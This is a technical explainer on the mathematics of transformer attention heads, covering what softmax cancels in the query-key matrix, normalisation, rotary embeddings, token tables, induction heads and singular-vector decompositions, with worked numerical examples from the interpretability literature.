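In the example head, let the tokens be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ again, and let $b_Q = (1,1)$. This bias adds 1 to the second token's dot product with every query and nothing to the first's. For a query from the first token, the dot products change from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1, so the head no longer gives the matching token more weight. Adding a key bias of $(5,5)$ then raises both dot products to 36 but leaves the weights unchanged.

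Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested this in the language models RoBERTa and BART by overwriting the biases in every attention layer. When they replaced the key biases with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, the final vectors of 100 sentences changed by at most about 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding. The same changes to the query biases changed some entries by up to 100. A film-review classifier based on RoBERTa-large kept its accuracy of 96.4 percent with random key biases but fell to 70.1 percent with random query biases. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch with and without key biases, and the test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250.

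Adding the same vector to all the keys of a head does not change its attention weights. This is another reason to distrust the cosine between two keys, which can take almost any value depending on the vector added. The entries of $b_Q$ are also hard to interpret, because a change of coordinates turns $b_Q$ into $M b_Q$, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains. The fixed advantage $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ stays the same.

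A head can give tokens such an advantage without a bias term. If every query token's vector contains the same component $c$, then $c^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ adds the same amount to token $j$'s score for every query, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) points out. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They split each residual-stream vector into features, a constant and an error. In heads that helped to repeat a name, the constant on the query side raised the scores of name tokens, which suggests that these heads favour names in general.

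*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) gives each head an extra learned score per key token, the same for all queries. During training, this score came to approximate the key's average score across all queries, more closely in deeper layers. A bright column in a heat map may therefore show only that a key has a large fixed advantage, not that it matches each query.

### Changes to the matrix that no input reveals

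The same cancellation leaves part of $W_{QK}$ undetermined. For any vectors $a$ and $b$, adding $ab^\top$ to the matrix adds $(a \cdot x_i)(b \cdot x_j)$ to the dot product of query and key. If $b$ has the same dot product with every key token's vector, the addition is constant along each row and softmax removes it.

In the example, $b = (1,1)$ has a dot product of 1 with both token vectors. With $a = (-3,-3)$,

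$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -3 \\ -3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For either query, the matching token still scores 1 higher than the other, so the attention is the same as with the identity, even though the negative diagonal seems to show a head that avoids matching tokens. With $a = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, the result has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, so its rank is 1, while the identity has rank 2. The attention weights therefore do not fully determine the rank of $W_{QK}$, its eigenvalues or its singular values (the strengths of its paired input and output directions), although $M$ cannot change any of these.

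This does not contradict the theorem about $M$, because the two matrices would give different weights for a token vector such as $(1,1)$, which this two-token model never produces. In real models, layer normalisation creates a case in which such a change leaves the attention weights exactly the same. It subtracts the mean from each vector, so the coordinates sum to zero, and $b = (1, \dots, 1)$ has a dot product of zero with every key token's vector before any rescaling. Approximate cases arise whenever all the tokens' vectors share a large common component.

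One remedy is to subtract the average key token's vector $\bar x$ and study $x_i^\top W_{QK}(x_j - \bar x)$. If $b$ has the same dot product with every $x_j$, its dot product with $x_j - \bar x$ is zero, so the part that doesn't affect the softmax weights drops out. But the result depends on which tokens are averaged. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to make the entries of different queries comparable.

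### Normalisation before the head

Most heads do not receive $x_i$ itself. Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned vector $\beta$. If $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean and $G$ the diagonal matrix of gains, the query becomes

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, W_Q G C\, x_i + (W_Q \beta + b_Q)$$

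One can treat $W_Q G C$ as the query matrix and the bracketed term as its bias, and do the same for the keys. A model with no $b_Q$ can therefore still have a query bias, $W_Q \beta$.

The factor $1/\sigma_i$ stays outside the matrix. On the query side, it scales the matching term equally for all keys, so it acts as a temperature. If there is a query bias, the factor also changes the size of the matching term relative to the term that depends only on the key. On the key side, $1/\sigma_j$ differs between keys and can change their ranking.

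Normalisation also complicates the removal of a component. Suppose a vector is $(3, 4)$ and the head uses only the first component. If, for simplicity, normalisation divides by the vector's length, 5, the head receives 0.6. Removing the second component changes the length to 3, so the head receives 1, even though the second component had no direct effect on the score. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation before they split up a score. The simplest such approximation keeps each $\sigma$ at its value from the original run. The parts then add up to the actual score, but a part does not show exactly how much the score would change without it.

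### Rotary embeddings

Most current language models encode position inside the head. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the rotations of a query and a key combine into one that depends only on their distance:

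$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

With RoPE, each distance between tokens has its own query-key matrix. The plain $W_{QK}$ is the matrix for distance zero, so it describes only how a token scores with itself. The error from using it at other distances depends on how fast each plane rotates. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) spells out the original settings, in which the first plane turns by one radian per token and the last plane of a 64-dimensional head turns by only about 0.13 radians, or 8 degrees, over 1,000 tokens. If a head matches queries and keys in the slow planes, $W_{QK}$ is still a good guide to its scores at moderate distances.

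Rotary embeddings also restrict $M$. If the rotation is a quarter turn, the matrices of the example give

$$W_Q^\top \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -13 \\ 2 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

whereas identity matrices would give the quarter turn itself. The two heads agree at distance zero and disagree here. To leave the scores unchanged at every distance, $M$ has to commute with all the rotations. If every plane has its own speed, this allows only a rotation and a scaling within each plane, as Yao and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both derive. A head with 64 dimensions keeps 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Position vectors added to the token vectors, as in the original transformer, leave the full freedom in place because they only change the head's input.

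Tran and colleagues suggest that rotary embeddings are popular because they leave fewer redundant parameters, so the same number of weights can express more functions. Their argument does not show that the extra functions are useful.

The remaining freedom is still enough to make cosines between keys unreliable. In a head with two planes, the keys $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1,0)$ are at right angles. If one triples the first plane of all keys and divides the first plane of all queries by three, every score stays the same, but the cosine rises to 0.8. The contribution of each plane to the score does have a fixed meaning. It equals

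$$\|q^{(p)}\|\,\|k^{(p)}\|\cos\big(\varphi_p + (j-i)\,\theta_p\big)$$

where $q^{(p)}$ and $k^{(p)}$ are the parts of the unrotated query and key in plane $p$, $\varphi_p$ is the angle from one to the other, and $\theta_p$ is how far the plane turns per token. The allowed changes preserve that angle and the product of the two lengths.

With rotary embeddings, the key bias no longer cancels. The term $b_Q^\top b_K$ becomes $b_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, b_K$, which favors some distances regardless of the tokens, and the other key-bias term favors distances that depend on the query. Overwriting the key biases would therefore change the attention in models such as Qwen2.5, which combines rotary embeddings with query and key biases, according to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026). In variants that leave some dimensions unrotated, any invertible matrix can still mix those dimensions,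 and a key bias confined to them still cancels.

Some models also normalise the queries and keys. *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that this normalisation, together with rotary embeddings, generally leaves only the sign of each plane free. The lengths and cosines of keys then become properties of the head, but the score is no longer bilinear, and the matrices $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$ alone do not determine it.

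### One matrix for biases and rotations

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing a separate matrix for each distance by moving the biases and rotations into the token vectors. $W_Q$ maps 768 dimensions onto 64, so if it has full rank, some residual-stream vector $c_Q$ satisfies $W_Q c_Q = b_Q$. The shortest such vector is $c_Q = W_Q^+ b_Q$, where $W_Q^+$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that a non-square matrix lacks. Adding $c_Q$ to every query token's vector has the same effect as the bias. In the example, a query bias of $(1,1)$ gives $c_Q = (0,1)$, so the bias has the same effect as adding the second token's vector to every query token's vector.

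A rotation of the query likewise corresponds to the matrix $W_Q^+ R_i W_Q$ applied to the token's vector. With the same two steps on the key side, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\tilde x_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, \tilde x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \tilde x_i = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q\,(x_i + c_Q), \qquad \tilde x_j = W_K^+ R_j W_K\,(x_j + c_K)$$

The companion note *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes this as translating and rotating the token vectors before comparing them. Any change to $M$ that rotary embeddings allow leaves $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ unchanged.

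The construction works numerically only if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do not shrink some directions far more than others. Franco and colleagues checked every head of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest was below 1,000 in every head and usually much lower.

This is useful in practice because each head needs only one matrix and one decomposition. But position still matters, because a feature that always has the same direction in $x_j$ has a different direction in $\tilde x_j$ at each position. We therefore can't tell from $W_{QK}$ alone at which distances two features match.

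### Quantities that are safe to interpret

In a head that does not normalise its queries and keys, the following quantities do not depend on $M$ or on anything that softmax cancels. With rotary embeddings, $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$ replaces $W_{QK}$ at each distance $j-i$.

- The score gap between two keys for the same query.
- $u^\top W_{QK}(v - v')$, which measures how much a component $u$ in the query token favours a key token with vector $v$ over one with vector $v'$.
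- The difference between two keys' fixed advantages, including any part that comes from normalisation or from a component shared by all query tokens.
- The subspaces of the residual stream that affect the score from the query side and from the key side, after subtracting the average key token's vector.
- The distance between two keys in terms of the scores they get from actual queries.
- With rotary embeddings, the contribution of each plane to a score gap.

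## Reading the query-key matrix as a table of tokens

To interpret an expression such as $u^\top W_{QK}(v - v')$, one must know what the vectors represent. In the first layer of an attention-only model, the residual stream contains only token embeddings, ignoring position. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the embeddings of the whole vocabulary therefore gives every score the head can compute.

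### One table for attention and one for output

Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column $e_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues multiply it onto both sides of the query-key matrix:

$$T = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E, \qquad T_{ba} = e_b^\top W_{QK}\, e_a$$

The table $T$ has a row for every query token $b$ and a column for every key token $a$. Dividing an entry by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ gives the score. Rotating the residual stream changes $W_{QK}$ but not $T$, because $W_E$ rotates too.

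The output-value matrix gets the same treatment, with the unembedding matrix $W_U$ on the left:

$$O = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The entry $O_{ca}$ is the amount the head would add to the logit of token $c$ if it gave token $a$ all its weight. In a one-layer model, the prediction after a text $t_1, \dots, t_i$ that ends in the token $b$ is then

$$\text{logit}(c) = (W_U W_E)_{cb} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, O_{c\,t_j}$$

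The first term depends only on the current token, so it can represent only which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds effects that involve an earlier token $a$, the current token $b$ and a possible next token $c$. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram because it skips the text between $a$ and $b$.

Many of the skip-trigrams in the paper copy an earlier word. Tokenizers usually have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for instance after an opening quotation mark. In some heads, $T$ has a large entry for the query "R" and the key " Ralph", and $O$ has a large entry from " Ralph" to "alph", which raises the logit of "alph". The head can therefore complete a name that occurred earlier in the text. The skip-trigram from "Israel" and a later "K" to "nes" is less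 obvious. It spells part of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

### Why "keep" leads to "in bay"

The mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" follow directly from the split into two tables. For a current token $b$, the word "keep" adds $A_{b,\text{keep}}\, O_{c,\text{keep}}$ to the logit of $c$. Its effect on the choice between "mind" and "bay" is the difference

$$A_{b,\text{keep}}\,\big(O_{\text{mind},\text{keep}} - O_{\text{bay},\text{keep}}\big)$$

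Only the attention weight depends on $b$, and it can't be negative. If "keep" raises "mind" more than "bay" after "in", it must do the same after "at". Suppose "keep" gets a weight of 0.5 in both cases and its entries in $O$ are 4 for both "mind" and "bay". All four phrases then gain 2. Changing the entries to 6 for "mind" and 2 for "bay" would help "keep in mind" but hurt "keep at bay".

The first term of the logit formula could raise "bay" after "at", but it would do so even in texts that don't contain "keep". Two heads could solve the problem, one attending from "in" and raising "mind", the other attending from "at" and raising "bay". That would be an inefficient way to store two phrases, and Elhage and colleagues think sharing one head is probably a good tradeoff for the model.

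### The limits of reading entries one by one

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Because $W_{QK}$ has low rank, 64 numbers per token on each side, or 6.4 million in total, determine all of $T$. This helps with the computation, but the table is still too long to read. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries. They compare their understanding of the model to that of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody can keep all of it in mind.

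In regression, when inputs are correlated, a single coefficient doesn't show how much a variable matters, because another variable can account for the same effect. Similarly, a head may have a score near zero for a pair of tokens only because a different head already handles that pair.

Searching a column of $T$, for example to find the query tokens that score highest with " Ralph", can also mislead, because raw scores aren't comparable between queries.

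Keys also compete for weight. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that a weight depends on all the tokens in the text so far, and this has larger consequences than a footnote suggests. Suppose a text starts with A or B, continues with C or D, and ends in Q. The next token is T after AC or BD, and F after AD or BC. If every earlier token added a fixed amount to the lead of T over F, say $f$ for the first and $g$ for the second, the model would need

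$$f(A)+g(C) > 0, \quad f(B)+g(D) > 0, \quad f(A)+g(D) < 0, \quad f(B)+g(C) < 0$$

This is impossible, because the first two sums and the last two have the same total. A list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths therefore can't solve the task, but a single layer with two heads can. In the first head, B scores far above C and D, while A scores far below them. If B is present, it takes nearly all the weight, and its output is zero. If A is present, the weight goes to C, which raises T, or to D, which raises F. The second head does the same with A and B swapped and T and F swapped.

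The tables still contain every score these heads use. But we can interpret the entry for Q and C only by comparing it with the entry for Q and B, so we have to read whole rows and know which tokens occur together in real texts.

### Heads that attend by position

With a position vector $p_i$ added to each token's vector, as in the toy models, the dot product for a query token $b$ at position $i$ and a key token $a$ at position $j$ becomes

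$$e_b^\top W_{QK}\, e_a + e_b^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_a + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$$

$T$ contains only the first term, but in a few heads of the one-layer models, position matters most. One of these heads attends to the current or previous token, whatever that token is. For such a head, we read the table with entries $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$, which has a row and a column for every position.

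A query-key matrix can pick out the previous token even though the same matrix is used at every distance. Suppose the position vectors consist of pairs $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$ with several frequencies $\omega$. Moving back by one position then rotates each pair by a fixed angle. If $W_{QK}$ contains those rotations, each pair contributes $\cos(\omega(i-1-j))$ to the score, which is largest at $j = i-1$. A single low-frequency pair would give a very broad peak, but the sum over several frequencies can have a sharp one. With rotary embeddings, the head instead has a separate token table for every distance.

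### A head that finds the largest number

With a small vocabulary, one can look at the whole table. Take a head that has to find the largest number in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 4, and let every score be 3 times the value of the key token. The table of scores is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 & 9 & 12 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 & 12 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 & 12 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 & 12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 & 9 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

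All rows are equal because the query token doesn't matter, so the table has rank one. On the sequence (1, 4, 2, 3), the head gives the 4 a weight of 0.95. On (3, 3, 3, 4), it gives the 4 only 0.87, because three tokens, instead of one, now score 3 below it. If the output-value matrix copies tokens, the logit of each number is proportional to the total weight on it, so 4 still has the largest logit, with a weight of 0.87 against 0.13 for the three 3s together. The head would fail on this sequence if the score gap between neighbouring numbers were below $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, because the 3s would then have more total weight than the 4.

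In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 models on a larger version of this task, with four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one head, 32 dimensions and no feed-forward block, and the models differ only in their random seed. On average, they answer correctly on 99.92 percent of all sequences.

Their query-key tables look much like the one above. The largest singular value, which measures the strength of the table's main pattern, is about 7,800, and the second is about 13. The main pattern is almost constant across query tokens but rises with the size of the number across key tokens, and the score goes up by 1.24 per unit on average. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower one. When the largest number appears with three copies of the number just below it, it still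 gets a weight of 0.53, which is enough. Position hardly matters, and deleting the position-dependent part of the scores left the accuracy unchanged. The output table mostly copies, except for the smallest numbers, which are the maximum in only about one sequence in 8,000.

### What the unexplained remainder costs

Gross and colleagues then tried to prove how accurate the models are without running them on all 16.8 million sequences. Such a proof has to assume that whatever it doesn't describe lowers accuracy as much as possible.

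| Method of proof | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.9% |
| Check the tables with up to three different tokens at a time | 95.3% |
| Check at most two tokens at a time, with the exact query-key table | 70.2% |
| As above, with a low-rank query-key table and a bound on differences within each row of the remainder | 67.5% |
| As above, but with the remainder bounded only by its largest singular value | 28.4% |

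The first proof takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, the second about 34 million and the others a few million each. Checking fewer tokens at a time already reduces accuracy a lot, because the proof must combine worst cases that never occur together.

The drop to 28.4 percent is due to the part of the query-key table that the main pattern leaves out. The largest singular value of this remainder is only 13, compared with 7,800 for the main pattern. But a bound based on that value alone allows two entries in the same row of the remainder to differ by up to $13\sqrt2$, which is a score gap of about 3.2 after dividing by $\sqrt{32}$. The main pattern separates neighbouring numbers by only 1.24, so the proof has to allow for a head that gives 40 a higher score than 42. Softmax depends only on the differences within each row, and bounding those directly recovers most of the drop.

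The problem gets worse when a proof simplifies more matrices separately. Gross and colleagues replaced the embedding, query and key matrices with rank-one versions, each with a small error. In the worst case, these errors compound to orders of magnitude more than the model's actual error, so the proof guarantees nothing.

The models work, so the low bounds show a gap in the explanation. The description "attend to larger numbers and copy them" is right, but it doesn't explain why the leftover numbers in the matrices never add up to a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. Among models with proofs of the same length, those with a more dominant main pattern tended to have tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, based on the accuracy the proofs guarantee and the computation they need.

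### When waves are better labels than tokens

In the previous task, the scores follow the obvious order of the numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a case in which the token table looks random until you change its labels. They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and a feed-forward block to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign.

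The query token is always "=", so each head uses only one row of its table, with a score $C[a]$ for each of the 113 numbers. The equals sign gives itself almost no weight. Softmax over the two numbers then reduces to

$$A_a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C[a]-C[b])}}$$

In the first head, $C[a]$ is close to a single wave:

$$C[a] \approx F\cos(w a) + G \sin(w a), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi \cdot 35}{113}$$

Going from one number to the next advances this wave by 35/113 of a turn, or about 112 degrees, so neighbouring numbers get very different scores and the 113 scores look erratic when listed in order. Numbers that are 42 apart get nearly the same score, because the wave makes almost exactly 13 full turns between them ($42 \times 35 = 13 \times 113 + 1$). A Fourier transform of the scores, which rewrites them as a sum of waves, has two large coefficients, and the rest are small. A single wave explains between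 92 and 99 percent of the variance in each of the four heads.

The model uses waves because they turn addition into multiplication, through identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

An attention head can supply such products because it multiplies weights by values. Over the range of scores in this model, the formula for $A_a$ is nearly a straight line, $A_a \approx 0.5 + E\,(C[a]-C[b])$ with a constant $E$. If $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the vectors the head would add for each number, its output is

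$$A_a f_a + (1-A_a) f_b \approx \tfrac12 (f_a + f_b) + E\,(C[a]-C[b])(f_a - f_b)$$

In two of the heads, both $C$ and $f$ consist of waves of the same frequency, so the last term contains the products required for the identity. The feed-forward block and the unembedding matrix turn these products into logits that peak at the correct sum. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the curve for $A_a$ with a straight line, the test loss fell slightly, so the model doesn't depend on the curvature of softmax here.

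The other two heads show that a striking pattern in a heat map can have little effect on the heads' combined output. Each has a clear wave pattern, but their scores are almost exactly opposite and their output tables are almost the same. When one gives $a$ a weight of 0.8, the other gives it about 0.2, so together they add about $f_a + f_b$ whatever the numbers are. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these heads serve only to enlarge the embeddings, which stay small because training penalizes large weights.

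Tests on the whole model support this reading. The model uses five frequencies, and removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it. Models trained from other random seeds used the same algorithm with different frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) also found a cosine shape in the trained query-key matrix of a transformer that does modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, later work found that other training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

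Arithmetic modulo 113 suggests waves to anyone who knows the mathematics. Ordinary language offers no such ready-made set of labels.

### Two layers and the induction head

In a second layer, the residual stream no longer contains only embeddings. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $h_i$ for what a first-layer head has added there. The dot product that a second-layer head computes then splits into four terms:

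$$(e_i + h_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j + h_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + h_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j + h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j$$

The first term is the token table again. The second is query-composition, in which the earlier head has changed what the query token matches. The third is key-composition, in which the earlier head has changed what the key token offers for matching, and the fourth combines the two. (Heads can also compose through their values, when the second head passes on what the first one moved. Elhage and colleagues found that this had little effect on the loss of their two-layer model.)

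The induction heads of the "Harry Potter" example depend on key-composition. Step by step, they work like this:

1. At "Potter", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds $W_{OV}^{(1)} e_{\text{Harry}}$ to the residual stream.
2. The second-layer head computes the key for "Potter" from this stream, so the key contains information about "Harry".
3. At the second "Harry", the same head computes a query from $e_{\text{Harry}}$. The query matches the key at "Potter", and "Potter" gets most of the weight.
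4. The head's output-value matrix copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "Potter" as the next word.

If the current token hasn't occurred before, no key matches, and the head attends to the first token of the text as a sink.

The matching in the third step has a token table of its own:

$$M = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_E$$

The rows of $M$ stand for the current token, and its columns stand for the token before the key token. An induction head needs large entries on the diagonal, where the two are the same. The head's direct table $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_E$ doesn't show this pattern, because it compares "Harry" with "Potter" and doesn't include the token before "Potter".

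$M$ is too large to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues test it through its eigenvalues. A matrix only scales its eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of $M$ corresponds to a combination of tokens that matches itself. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but those of $M$ were overwhelmingly positive for every induction head in the two-layer model. The eigenvalues of each induction head's output table were also overwhelmingly positive, as copying requires. By the same test on output tables, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied tokens.

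Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of matching, but they don't prove it for every token. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 4.4 and 1.6, yet the second token scores the first one higher than itself.

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ relative to its two factors. Their original diagram, distorted by a bug in their code, showed no notable composition except key-composition with a single first-layer head. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this small model is more complicated than the four steps suggest. They also describe how some induction heads in other models match more than one preceding token.

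### Why token tables lose force with depth

In a model with 12 heads per layer, the vector that enters the second layer is a sum of 13 parts, one embedding and 12 head outputs. A second-layer score therefore has $13^2 = 169$ terms, each with its own table of 2.5 billion entries. In the third layer, the number is $169^2 = 28{,}561$, because every part can also pass through a second-layer head. Most of these terms also depend on the attention patterns of earlier heads, which change with the text. Elhage and colleagues could analyze their two-layer model because most of its heads hardly composed, which left only a few tables to examine.

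Feed-forward blocks make the expansion impossible because their output isn't a linear function of the tokens. They can also compute properties that no single token has, such as whether a text is a legal document. A token table has no row or column for such a property, even if a head responds to it.

Later methods therefore look for other labels. Franco and colleagues use the matrix's singular vectors, the directions that it pairs most strongly. Kamath and colleagues split the vectors of the two tokens into features, whichever layers produced them, and compute how much each pair of features adds to the score. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights into simpler parts, and other researchers train models in which most weights are zero from the start.

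## Singular vectors and symmetry of the query-key matrix

A token table is labelled with vocabulary tokens, so it stops being useful once the residual stream holds more than embeddings. The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ depends only on the matrix, so it works in any layer. It finds pairs of directions that the matrix connects, one for the query token and one for the key token. These directions may not match features that a person could recognise.

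### The score as a sum of products

The decomposition splits the matrix into at most $d_{\text{head}}$ terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

The $u_k$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive and usually listed from largest to smallest. Each term of the score is the product of $\sigma_k$, the query token's component along $u_k$, and the key token's component along $v_k$. The decomposition is the same for any $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that give the same product $W_{QK}$.

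Take a head with two dimensions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -4 \\ 8 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 5 \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query token $(-1, 2)$ contains $u_1$ with strength 1 and $u_2$ with strength 2. For the key token $(3,1)$, the two terms are $10 \times 1 \times 3 = 30$ and $5 \times 2 \times 1 = 10$, which gives a dot product of 40. For a second key token, $(3,0)$, the terms are 30 and 0. The first term is larger for both keys, but it is the same for both, so it cancels in the softmax, and the first key's higher attention weight comes entirely from the second term.

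Flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together leaves their term in the attention score unchanged. The term is positive when one token's component along $u_k$ and the other's along $v_k$ have the same sign, whether positive or negative. One singular pair can therefore connect two unrelated pairs of features, one with positive components and the other with negative components.

### Early evidence from GPT-2

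Elhage and colleagues measured how closely two heads work together by the size of the product of their matrices. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, this measure was mostly noise. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) got a clearer signal by splitting one of the two matrices into its singular terms and measuring each term separately.

Merullo and colleagues studied the task in which a model must supply "Mary" after John hands something over. Some heads, called inhibition heads, keep a later "mover" head from attending to John. In one inhibition head (layer 8, head 6, or 8.6 for short), one of the output-value matrix's 64 terms fitted the mover head's query-key matrix far better than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the best-fitting term of a single inhibition head generally cut the mover head's preference for Mary, measured as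 a difference between attention weights, by 7 to 14 percent. When they replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of that term's output direction, changing the multiple switched the mover head's attention from one name to the other. The direction encodes whether a name came first or second, not which name it is.

This is good evidence that one head can write along a single direction that another head reads. But the singular vectors come from the earlier head's output-value matrix, not from a query-key matrix. The method found nothing for key-composition, which induction heads rely on.

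Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for the same task. They split the score of each strongly attended token into 64 terms, one for each pair of singular vectors of the query-key matrix. They then removed the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually no more than 20 terms remained, and often only two or three. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, used mainly one term, head 8.6 used about six, and head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the same token, used many.

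The low counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the counting rule can produce a short list even from random terms. If 64 terms were random numbers with an average of zero, their sum would typically be about eight times the size of one term, and the five largest would already exceed that. It is harder to explain by chance why each head kept using the same terms across prompts. Franco and Crovella also removed the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the later head's selected directions. In almost all the connections tested, this lowered the model's preference for the right name, and doubling that part raised it. The edits were tiny, with a cosine above 0.999 between the vectors before and after.

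### A toy model with known features

Neither paper explains why singular vectors should be related to features. The definition of singular vectors doesn't require it, and singular vectors are always orthogonal, whereas features in superposition overlap. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied the question in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a model where they could observe both.

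The model has $N$ features, each a learned vector in $D$ dimensions. A token is a sum of features, each present at random and with a random strength. One part of the model is trained to recover the strengths from the token's vector, and this training penalises overlap between features. The other part is an attention head with one query and several keys. It is trained to match a softmax over target scores, which are higher when the query token contains one feature of a chosen pair and the key token contains the other. Training adjusts the feature vectors and the head's matrices together.

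Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs, each with its own axis along which the two features pointed in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that should attend when feature 0 is in the query token and feature 1 is in the key token. After training, $W_{QK}$ had a single large singular value, whose singular vectors $u$ and $v$ pointed along feature 0 and feature 1 respectively. Both features had also become orthogonal to all the others, which left 18 features to share the other eight dimensions.

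The larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 attended pairs, with target scores falling evenly from 26 to 7. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values had the same order as the target scores. In a run with four pairs, the strongest pair lined up first, by about step 1,500 of 10,000, and the next thousands of steps later.

### Whitened features

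For a single attended pair, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella prove what the head learns. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the features that occur in query tokens and $b_1, \dots, b_N$ those in key tokens, with $a_1$ and $b_1$ as the attended pair. Every feature is present independently with the same probability. Define

$$S_Q = \sum_i a_i a_i^\top, \qquad S_K = \sum_i b_i b_i^\top$$

These matrices measure how crowded each direction is with features. The head that minimises the training loss is then

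$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,\big(S_Q^{-1} a_1\big)\big(S_K^{-1} b_1\big)^\top$$

with a constant $\alpha$. It has rank one, so its singular vectors point along $S_Q^{-1}a_1$ and $S_K^{-1}b_1$. Multiplying by the inverse is called whitening. It turns the vector away from directions that many other features share.

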